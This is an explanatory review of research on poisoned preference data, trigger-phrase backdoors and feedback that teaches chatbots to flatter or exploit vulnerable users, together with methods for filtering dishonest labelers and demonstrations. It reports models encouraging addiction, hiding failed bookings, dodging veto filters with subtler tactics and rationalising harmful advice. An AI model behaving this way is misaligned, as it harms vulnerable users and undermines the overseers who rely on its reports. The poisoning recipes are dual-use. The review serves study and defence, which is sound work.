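Sincere labelers can create the same kind of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human comparisons in which people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's own views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when optimising for such preferences makes a chatbot flatter its users. To a first approximation, flattery grows if replies that endorse the user's view have a higher average reward than those that don't. Its analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so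 it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Best-of-Venom: praise for a brand

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the whole sequence from bad labels to changed behaviour. They tried to make a chatbot praise or criticise one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, when answering unrelated questions. They had Google's PaLM 2 language model rewrite good replies to mention the target, and added comparisons that favoured the intended message, all without human labelers.

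The researchers added these comparisons to two public datasets. The additions equaled 4.6% of the original comparisons in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 1% in a dataset built from Reddit users' votes. The researchers also added some of the rewritten replies to the supervised fine-tuning examples, so the chatbot learned from bad demonstrations as well as bad preferences.

On the Reddit data, the reward models preferred the rewritten reply to the original good one 90% of the time, compared with 65% for a reward model trained on clean data. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 73%, so a developer who checked only that number would not have noticed the problem.

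The effect also spread slightly beyond the targets. When the researchers swapped each target for something similar, such as Coca-Cola for Pepsi, the reward models trained on the altered Reddit data still scored the rewritten replies higher 75% of the time.

To train the chatbot, the researchers had it write 32 replies to each prompt, kept the reply that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned it on those replies. They repeated this three times. The table shows how often the top-scoring reply carried the intended message for five of the 24 combinations of target, attitude and dataset.

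| Intended message | Dataset | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for Coca-Cola | HH-RLHF | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Praise for Pfizer | Reddit | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Praise for Coca-Cola | Reddit | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Criticism of Coca-Cola | HH-RLHF | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Criticism of Pfizer | HH-RLHF | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

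The researchers counted an attack as successful if the rate at which the chatbot produced the message kept rising and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was much easier to instil than criticism. The starting rate also mattered, as it did for the planted exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied. When the fine-tuned chatbot already produced the message more than 5.3% of the time, the attack always succeeded.

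Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among replies from the chatbot trained on the altered data. The clean model seldom picked the planted message until most of the replies contained it. The researchers therefore recommend using different sources for the fine-tuning examples and the comparisons, so that one group of contributors can't corrupt both. A smaller reward model gave no reliable protection.

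The experiment used only one chatbot, with 11 billion parameters, and one training method. The attack would also be easy to notice in use, since users would soon complain about a chatbot that brings up Coca-Cola in every answer.

### PoisonBench: behaviour hidden behind a trigger

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied changes that are harder to notice because they appear only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. They trained 22 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. The bad data again came from the researchers and a language model. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini inserted a name such as Tesla or Starbucks into the preferred replies for 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons. In another, the researchers swapped the better and worse replies in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings come from a language model.

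The results varied widely between models. With the trigger phrase present, the share of replies that mentioned the inserted name rose by an average of 82 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data.

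The swapped labels mainly made models less helpful and worse at following instructions when the trigger was present. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. A separate reward model produced these scores, so they are estimates of what people would think of the replies.

A model could also extend the pattern to prompts that the bad labels had not covered. In one experiment, each prompt stated the current year, and the researchers corrupted only the comparisons dated 2024 or 2025. Meta's Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2023 and 27 on those dated 2024. It scored 28 and 32 on prompts dated 2026 and 2027, though no training prompt had those dates.

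To see how much bad data was necessary, the researchers varied its share from 0.01% to 5%. The rate at which a model mentioned the name grew roughly exponentially with that share. In their fitted equations, each additional percentage point of bad data multiplied the rate by between 1.8 and 6.2, depending on the model and the name.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of bad data can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their equations suggest otherwise for very small shares, because adding 0.1% of bad data would multiply an already tiny rate by at most 1.2. But the equations are only rough. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, the equation predicts a rate of about 6% when 3% of the data is bad, but the measured rate was about 65%.

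The researchers also compared five ways of training Llama-2-7b on preferences. DPO was the most vulnerable, with an average fall of 30 points when the trigger was present, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) was the most resistant, with a fall of 23 points. DPO keeps rewarding a model for widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, while IPO trains it toward a gap of fixed size. The researchers suggest that this makes IPO less likely to overfit a few bad labels. However, IPO also changed the model's behaviour without the trigger more than the other methods did.

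A method called rDPO, which corrects for flipped labels, did little better than DPO, with a fall of 29 points. It assumes that labels are flipped at random at a known rate e. Such flips shrink a preference's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, and rDPO reverses this. If 10% of labels are random flips, it turns an observed 74% back into 80%. The assumption fails when the flipped labels all fall on one topic. In the earlier example with 2% dishonest labels, the correction would turn the observed 27% into 26%, slightly further from the honest 80%.

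Filtering the data worked much better. Keeping only the best tenth of the comparisons, as ranked by an automatic score for instruction-following, reduced the loss of helpfulness in Llama-3-8b from 48 points to 8. But this discards 90% of the data, and it works only if the bad examples score poorly. Filtering with Llama Guard, a model that screens replies for unsafe content, made almost no difference, probably because being unhelpful doesn't make a reply unsafe.

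Bad demonstrations had a larger effect than bad preferences. When Fu and colleagues inserted the names into the supervised fine-tuning examples instead, mentions rose by an average of 86 points for Microsoft's Phi-2, compared with under 4 points with bad preferences. For Llama-3-8b, they rose by 95 points, compared with 43.

### LLM Hypnosis: votes from a single user

Ordinary chatbot users can't write the model's replies or add comparisons. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* what one user could achieve with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. They simulated a user who led the model to produce false or insecure answers some of the time and then gave those answers a thumbs-up. They mixed these votes with data from UltraFeedback, which stood in for other users' feedback.

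In the main experiments, 10% of 2,000 training examples came from the simulated user. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They tested it on prompts without the user's manipulative instructions. On multiple-choice questions about invented creatures, the model chose the false description up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

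The number of bad votes mattered more than their share. With 100 bad votes and 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't correct the false claim. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for demonstrations with a trigger. A large provider therefore can't assume that its millions of other users will outweigh a few hundred coordinated votes on a topic that gets little other feedback.

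The multiple-choice results overstate what a user would see. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the invented creature was, the model usually went back to its original answer. Even when half of 10,000 examples were bad, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

Insecure code was the exception. With only 200 bad votes, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding problems. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it knows. If so, exploits that a model can already perform are a greater risk than false beliefs.

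A single user's votes also seem to be much more dangerous under some training methods than under others. With DPO, the false answers appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. The 11% is far below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced with the same kind of votes, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' effects as comparable.

### How realistic are these experiments?

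In all three studies, researchers chose the target, wrote or generated the bad data, and made sure that all of it pushed in the same direction. None recruited people to label dishonestly. Real exploiters would be less consistent, since some would lose interest or misunderstand the plan. People who cheat to save time wouldn't coordinate, so their labels would mostly resemble random flips.

The attackers in Best-of-Venom and PoisonBench also had more power than most labelers, because they could change the text of the replies. A contributor to an open public dataset could plausibly do this, but a paid worker who compares two replies from a developer's model can only choose between them. The simulated user in LLM Hypnosis had more realistic powers, but commercial providers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

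However, the experiments may understate what a patient group could do. The researchers used fixed datasets and trained each model only once or for a few rounds. A provider that retrains its chatbot on new feedback would give the same users another chance each time, with a chatbot already slightly more likely to produce the answers they want to reward.

Developers can avoid dishonest labels on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO with rule-based rewards leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. But a model can still learn to fool the check, as in the Countdown-Code experiment. A program also has no rule for checking many of the qualities people want in a chatbot, such as tact or good writing.

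## Can a model learn to exploit only the users who reward it?

A model can learn to mistreat a small group of users without copying any bad examples. If those users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise these users from what they write, it gets the most reward by giving them harmful replies and treating everyone else well. The direct evidence comes from simulated users.

### Why the size of the group hardly matters

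Suppose a chatbot can give either a sound reply or a harmful one, such as telling a gambler that a big win is close. Most users rate the sound reply 1 and the harmful reply 0. A few users are "gameable", Williams and colleagues' term for people a model can get to approve of harmful behaviour. These users rate the harmful reply 1 and the sound reply 0.5. The table shows the average rating that three policies would earn.

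| Gameable share of users | Sound replies to everyone | Harmful replies to everyone | Harmful replies to gameable users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The policy in the last column always earns the most reward, but it requires the model to identify gameable users. If it can't, sound replies earn more reward than the other remaining policy unless more than two thirds of users are gameable.

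The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't protect a small group of users from being exploited. A policy that changes its behaviour with only 2% of users is penalised only in those conversations. The extra reward and the penalty shrink together as the group gets smaller, so the group's size doesn't affect the trade-off between them. Size does affect how quickly the model learns, because a smaller group provides fewer conversations.

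Most real cues are imperfect, and then size matters again. Let a be what the model gains by giving a gameable user the harmful reply, b what it loses by giving it to anyone else, and g the gameable share. If a cue is k times as common among gameable users as among the rest, harmful replies to users who show it pay off when:

k > (b/a) × (1 − g)/g

In the example, a is 0.5 and b is 1. If half of the users are gameable, the cue needs to be only twice as common among them as among other users, but if 2% are, it needs to be 98 times as common.

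### Four simulated tasks

Williams and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four tasks. In "therapy-talk", users discussed problems such as gambling or drug use with a therapy chatbot. In "action-advice", they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The other two tasks were booking a ticket with a tool that always failed and answering political questions from users with strong views. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations.

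Another copy of Llama simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action-advice, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up votes and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down votes. They trained the chatbot on these votes with KTO, the method Hillel and colleagues also used. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process.

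At first, all the simulated users were gameable. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging addictions, hiding failed bookings, leaving out the risks of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. For example, in the action-advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

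The researchers then mixed the two kinds of user in therapy-talk. Every user came with a profile that the chatbot could read, as if it remembered earlier sessions. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. The model playing the user also received different instructions for each group. Under these conditions, the chatbot learned to target gameable users even when they were just 2% of all users, and the effect showed little sign of fading as the group shrank.

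In one comparison, a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users answered the same message under two different user profiles. The message came from a restaurant owner who was trying to stay off methamphetamine. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot told him to take a small dose to get through the week. When his profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot suggested exercise and meditation.

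### What the model needs to recognise a user

Calling someone gullible in a profile gives the model an obvious cue, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues. Half of the users in these tests were gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the profiles described people as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may initially make a model more careful.

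In another version, both groups started with identical information, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the conversation. It often guessed wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The researchers expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, which fits the calculation above. If only 2% of users were gameable, behaving harmfully on an uncertain guess would rarely be worth the risk.

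### Fixes that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could have underestimated the problem.

They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that judged replies against written principles and one that used vetoed replies as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was best across all four tasks.

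On the booking task, vetoes led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it then tried a subtler tactic, talking users out of booking at all. The veto model often missed this, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

In therapy-talk and political questions, the vetoes removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering each conversation separately may therefore be too weak when all the remaining feedback rewards the same kind of behaviour.

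Standard tests missed much of the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with users) and one of toxic language. Training often had no effect on these scores, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

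Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked it to think in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Later tests with more models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the tasks with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. A separate language model scored how harmful each reply was, and the researchers compared the scores for gameable and non-gameable users.

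Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy-talk but more in the other two tasks. The rank correlation between model size and targeting, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.84 for therapy-talk, 0.81 for action-advice and 0.72 for political questions.

To find out why, the researchers gradually made action-advice more like therapy-talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to stop targeting from increasing with model size. The results resembled those for therapy-talk only when the profiles also stated who was vulnerable and the two groups wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to become more careful when a prompt openly describes someone as vulnerable, but they are also better at exploiting subtle cues, such as a message that asks for approval. The favourite-colour result also suggests this.

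Safety training gave some protection in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size targeted them very little. Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained with GRPO, argue that it helps preserve this protection because it compares only a few replies for each prompt, and a harmful one is rarely among them. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best conversations out of 160, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance of being selected.

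A developer could not have picked out the risky models before training. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models showed no difference between the two groups at that stage, but after training, the smallest of the three targeted gameable users more than still smaller models did. Most safety benchmarks also failed to predict targeting, but a sycophancy test predicted it well in action-advice, though not in therapy-talk. These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 11 models, none of them near the size of today's leading systems.

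### Feedback from real users

Real users sometimes reward replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave the user with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe form, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary.

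The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's moral judgements or sent messages it had written, which they often regretted. It was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Asking for ratings later might therefore catch some of the harm, but not harm that users never notice.

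These ratings could teach a model to target such users, but the study doesn't show that this happened. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better reply. They also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the reply that this model scored highest, from as many as 32, didn't much change how common disempowering replies were.

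*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot directly on users' reactions. The signal was a heart emoji that users of Meta AI could add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, mostly in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation, so it could learn to favor different replies in different situations.

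In a live test, the version trained most heavily on this signal received 28% more hearts, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Models trained with too much weight on hearts learned to end messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counter the problem. Their results show a model exploiting real users' feedback, but don't show it singling out vulnerable people.

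### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behavior on too much focus on short-term feedback.

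OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

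Nothing in these accounts shows that a minority of users caused the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) suggests that the cause was users in general. Four employees told the reporters that people in the trial preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return each day. The flattery was also easy for anyone to see. When one user jokingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The episode looks more like the experiments in which every user was gameable than those in which only 2% were.

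The failure of OpenAI's checks is still relevant to targeting. The results of its automated tests and its trial with users looked good, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. These checks missed behaviour that users noticed within days, so they would be even less likely to catch behaviour that affected only a few people.

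### Testing each group separately

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 75% of a group that makes up 2% of users, and to nobody else. The overall rate is 1.5%, which a developer might dismiss as occasional error. If the developer tested 200 users from that group and 200 other users, they would see about 150 harmful replies, all to users in the group.

A larger random sample is an inefficient way to find small groups. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A developer would need to randomly sample about 143,000 users to expect 100 from that group.

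Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, offer a better design. They tested 15 models as customer-service assistants, with instructions from the business to promote an option that the model would not normally recommend. Each customer message came in two versions, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers measured how often the assistant used the customer's situation to push the option, then calculated:

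targeting = rise among vulnerable customers − rise among matched customers

The rise is how much the measure changes when the business adds its instruction. In the nine open models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for distressed customers. Targeting was negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so different vulnerabilities need separate tests.

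The models in this experiment were following an instruction, but a developer could use the same method to compare a model before and after training on user feedback. If harmful replies rose from 1% to 16% for one version of a message and from 1% to 3% for the other, targeting would be 13 percentage points. The tests should include multi-turn conversations, because a model may need to talk to a user before it can recognise them.

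Matched messages reveal only the differences that a tester thinks to include, and few testers would compare users who like red with users who like blue. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of prompt used in training, but usually only the developer can do this. Automated judges will miss some of these replies. The best detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained were right 79% of the time when judging from a single reply whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation, and they did worse on vulnerabilities absent from their training data.

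## Can exploiters be found and removed from the data?

Developers can find most exploiters who cheat often and leave many answers to check. People who cheat only occasionally are much harder to find, and developers who check only results will keep answers from exploiters whose tricks succeed.

A simple rule can remove a known problem, such as the abandoned games in the NetHack collection. For other problems, a developer needs a way to detect them, such as a trained model or a comparison with other people's behaviour, and has to decide what to do with the data it flags.

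### Judging answers and judging people

Suppose each labeler marks ten messages as safe or unsafe. Trolls make up 5% of the labelers and give the wrong label 80% of the time, while everyone else is always right. This makes 4% of the labels wrong. The developer has a checker that flags 90% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones.

Removing individual examples means discarding every flagged label. Of 10,000 labels, 400 are wrong, and the checker flags 360 of them. It also flags 960 of the 9,600 correct labels, so only 360 of the 1,320 discarded labels, or 27%, are wrong.

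Removal by person counts each labeler's flags. The checker flags a troll's label with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and an honest person's with probability 10%. If f is this probability, the chance that someone collects at least five flags in ten labels is:

P(5 or more flags) = Σ C(10, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(10 − k), for k from 5 to 10

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of ten. A troll has a 98% chance of getting five or more flags, and an honest person has a 0.16% chance. If the developer removes everyone with at least five flags, 97% of the people removed are trolls.

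| | No removal | Flagged labels removed | Flagged people removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the remaining data | 4% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Right labels lost | None | 10% | About 1% |

The second method works so well because these trolls are repeatedly wrong. If they flipped only 20% of their labels, the checker would flag 26% of their labels, and the five-flag rule would catch only about 9% of the trolls. More labels per person would help. With 100 labels each and a limit of 20 flags, the developer would catch about 93% of these occasional trolls, and 96% of the people removed would be trolls.

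The calculation assumes that the checker wrongly flags labels from all honest people at the same rate. If it flagged 40% of the labels from honest people with unusual views, the five-flag rule would remove 37% of those people.

### SafetyMix

Ju and colleagues compared the two approaches in SafetyMix, their benchmark of simulated trolls. They took messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were trolls, whose labels the researchers altered. They then trained a model with 128 million parameters on 200 messages to classify messages as safe or unsafe.

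The ordinary trolls flipped 80% of their labels. Master trolls did the same on messages that crowdworkers had deliberately made hard to classify. Safe trolls marked everything safe, and unsafe trolls marked everything unsafe. The benchmark also included lazy trolls, who added random errors, and gaslight trolls, who submitted only subtly harmful messages and marked them safe.

The researchers had no clean data for building a checker, so they built one from the contaminated data. They split the data into several parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others and used it to predict that part's labels. They treated a label as suspicious if it differed from the prediction. One method removed the suspicious labels, another removed all the data from users with too many of them, and a third removed the worst users first and then the remaining suspicious labels.

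The table shows the trained model's error rate on clean test messages, counting safe and unsafe messages equally. For the last row, the researchers used their own records to remove the trolls' data.

| Removed before training | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Master trolls | Safe trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
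| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| All troll data (oracle) | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method cut the error from 31% to 12% for ordinary trolls, close to the 8% that perfect knowledge would allow. Removing only users did worse than removing only labels, unlike in the calculation above. Ju and colleagues think removing users was too severe, because even these trolls label some messages correctly. The checker was also much weaker than the imaginary one, since 40% of the labels it learned from were wrong. Only 54% of what the combined method removed was troll data.

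When everyone was honest, filtering raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5% or 6%. But a developer who doesn't know whether there are any trolls has to accept that increase either way.

None of the methods helped against gaslight trolls, and most increased the error. Removing suspicious users eliminated 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and no honest ones, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. The researchers suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtly harmful messages. The trolls supplied all the data on such messages, an extreme case of a local majority, so a checker trained on that data learns to label them as the trolls did.

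The benchmark has far more trolls and far less data than most real collections, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the error rates. The researchers also tested the main idea on messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. They scored each message as follows, using an existing safety classifier:

score = α × (score of this message) + (1 − α) × (average score of the same user's other messages)

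For various values of the weight α, this score was better than the message's own score at identifying messages that crowdworkers had judged bad. The users who wrote the messages hadn't labelled anything, so the test shows that bad behaviour is concentrated in certain people, but it doesn't show that the method can find dishonest labellers.

### Demonstrations that don't fit the rest

Many methods for cleaning demonstrations look for recordings that disagree with the others. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The developer chooses how many demonstrations to trust in total. The algorithm then searches for the weights that minimize the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the policy more random, so its weight should fall to zero.

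The researchers tested the method on simple control problems, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, using bad demonstrations they had constructed. The method ignored these as long as good demonstrations outnumbered them. When most demonstrations were bad, it produced a nearly random policy, as did the competing methods. Purely random demonstrations were easier to detect, even when they were the majority in a small grid world.

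Removing the least predictable recordings has a weakness when the bad demonstrations come from exploiters. At the locked gate, players who use the glitch all push at the same corner, while honest players may search for the key in many different ways. The method might therefore discard confused beginners before it discards anyone who uses the glitch.

*Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) provides some evidence on people's deliberate errors. Fifteen people with no robotics experience controlled a simulated or real robot arm through a phone app. Some struggled but finished the task, and others failed. The first author provided most of the deliberate failures, such as picking up a spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table, as well as most of the correct demonstrations.

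The method trains a policy together with a weight for each demonstration, and lowers the weight of any demonstration whose actions or path are hard to predict from the rest of the data. It assumes that most demonstrations are correct and that correct ones resemble one another. Bad demonstrations made up 20% of each dataset.

| Task | Clumsy successes missed | Honest failures missed | Deliberate failures missed |
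|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Moving a can | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Closing a drawer | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Picking up a spoon | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| All tasks | 8% | 14% | 26% |

Sojib and Begum explain that the deliberate failures resemble the correct demonstrations because an expert handled the robot skilfully in both. Skilled exploiters' demonstrations would resemble correct ones for the same reason. The method still helped with honest failures. After it removed the suspected ones, a policy's success rate rose from 20% to 100% on the spoon task and from 23% to 52% on the nut task.

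Developers can also correct demonstrations instead of removing them. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that a person who moved a robot slightly wrong had meant a nearby action. Their algorithm adjusts each action, within a set radius, to make the whole dataset more consistent. They tested it on data from several sources, including 20 human demonstrators. The method suits people who make small errors in carrying out what they intended. It wouldn't correct a player who pushes at the wall on purpose, because small adjustments can't turn that into a search for the key.

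### Comparing data with trusted examples

A developer who has a small set of demonstrations known to be honest doesn't need most of the others to be honest. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) used such a set to save the good parts of tampered demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a trained program playing LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, and Dasgupta altered some of the program's actions to simulate an attack.

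The method cuts each demonstration into two or three parts and compares every part with the trusted ones. It measures how often both contain the same actions in the same situations, and how far apart their paths are. A classifier then accepts or rejects each part. The classifier was right 69% to 75% of the time and accepted fewer than 10% of the tampered demonstrations.

In one test, Dasgupta altered 60% of the demonstrations, changing 60% of the actions in each, starting near the end. Training on all the demonstrations gave a median score of −17. The method kept the first halves of the demonstrations and rejected the second halves, and the score rose to 270, about the same as with clean data. In many other tests, the method rejected every part. The score was then always 268.76 when demonstrations were cut in two and always 255.52 when they were cut in three. This suggests that the policy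 had learned from the trusted demonstrations alone, and that much of the protection came from having them.

Dasgupta added an exception for good play that looks unusual. The method accepts a rejected part of a demonstration if it earns nearly as much reward as the trusted demonstrations. Without this exception, the classifier would have discarded at least half of the usable data when 30% of the demonstrations were tampered with. But an exploit also looks unusual and earns a high reward, so the exception would readmit demonstrations from players who use glitches.

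Newer methods use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, start by training a policy on all the demonstrations. For each recorded moment, they calculate its gradient, the direction in which learning from that moment would push the policy's parameters. They do the same for ten trusted demonstrations. The score of a moment is its closest match:

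score = the highest value of (gradient of a trusted moment) · (gradient of this moment)

Both gradients have length 1, so a score of 1 means the two moments push the policy in exactly the same direction. The method averages the scores over each recording and keeps the recordings with the highest averages.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 200 human demonstrations of moving a can with a simulated arm. Half were failures, which Sojib and Begum say the person made on purpose, for instance by throwing the can away. When the method kept 100 demonstrations, 99.4% of the recorded moments in them came from successful ones. The policy trained on them succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. In a test with a real robot that had to grasp a banana, 83.6% of the moments the method kept came from successes, up from 58.7% before filtering.

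The researchers had advantages that a developer may lack. They knew how many demonstrations were good and kept exactly that number. They also left the reaching movement out of the trusted examples, because successes and failures both contain it. Averaging over a whole recording could similarly hide a brief exploit. If a player explores honestly for ten minutes and slips through the wall for two seconds, those two seconds hardly affect the average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate good and bad stretches of one recording.

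In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to preference labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and flipped some of the labels, 6.56% to favour longer replies in one experiment and 4.17% to favour flattering ones in another. They also built trusted sets in which the preferred reply was concise or free of flattery. They found the flipped labels better with influence scores than with several other methods, including asking GPT-4o.

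They then applied the method to the original labels, with no flips added. Human annotators examined 100 flagged comparisons and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Deleting all 100 would have removed slightly more good labels than bad ones, so the flags are more useful as a list for someone to check. The trusted set also determines what the method can find, and a set built to detect flattery may miss people who reward insecure code.

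### Scoring demonstrations by trial runs

Instead of trusted examples, a developer can use the trained policy's own successes and failures. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task, often fewer than 100 times in total. They then train a small classifier to distinguish the successful attempts from the failed ones, and use it to discard demonstrations that look like failures. This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points on simulated and real robot tasks.

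All of these demonstrations completed the task, but some used strategies that work for a person and not for the robot, such as gripping a spoon by its edge. The method removes what the policy can't reproduce, so it may remove an exploit that needs perfect timing but not one that the policy has mastered.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) links each demonstration to the outcomes more directly. It estimates how much the demonstration contributed to every action in a trial run, adds up these contributions, and reverses the sign of the total if the run failed. The demonstration's score is the average of these totals over all runs.

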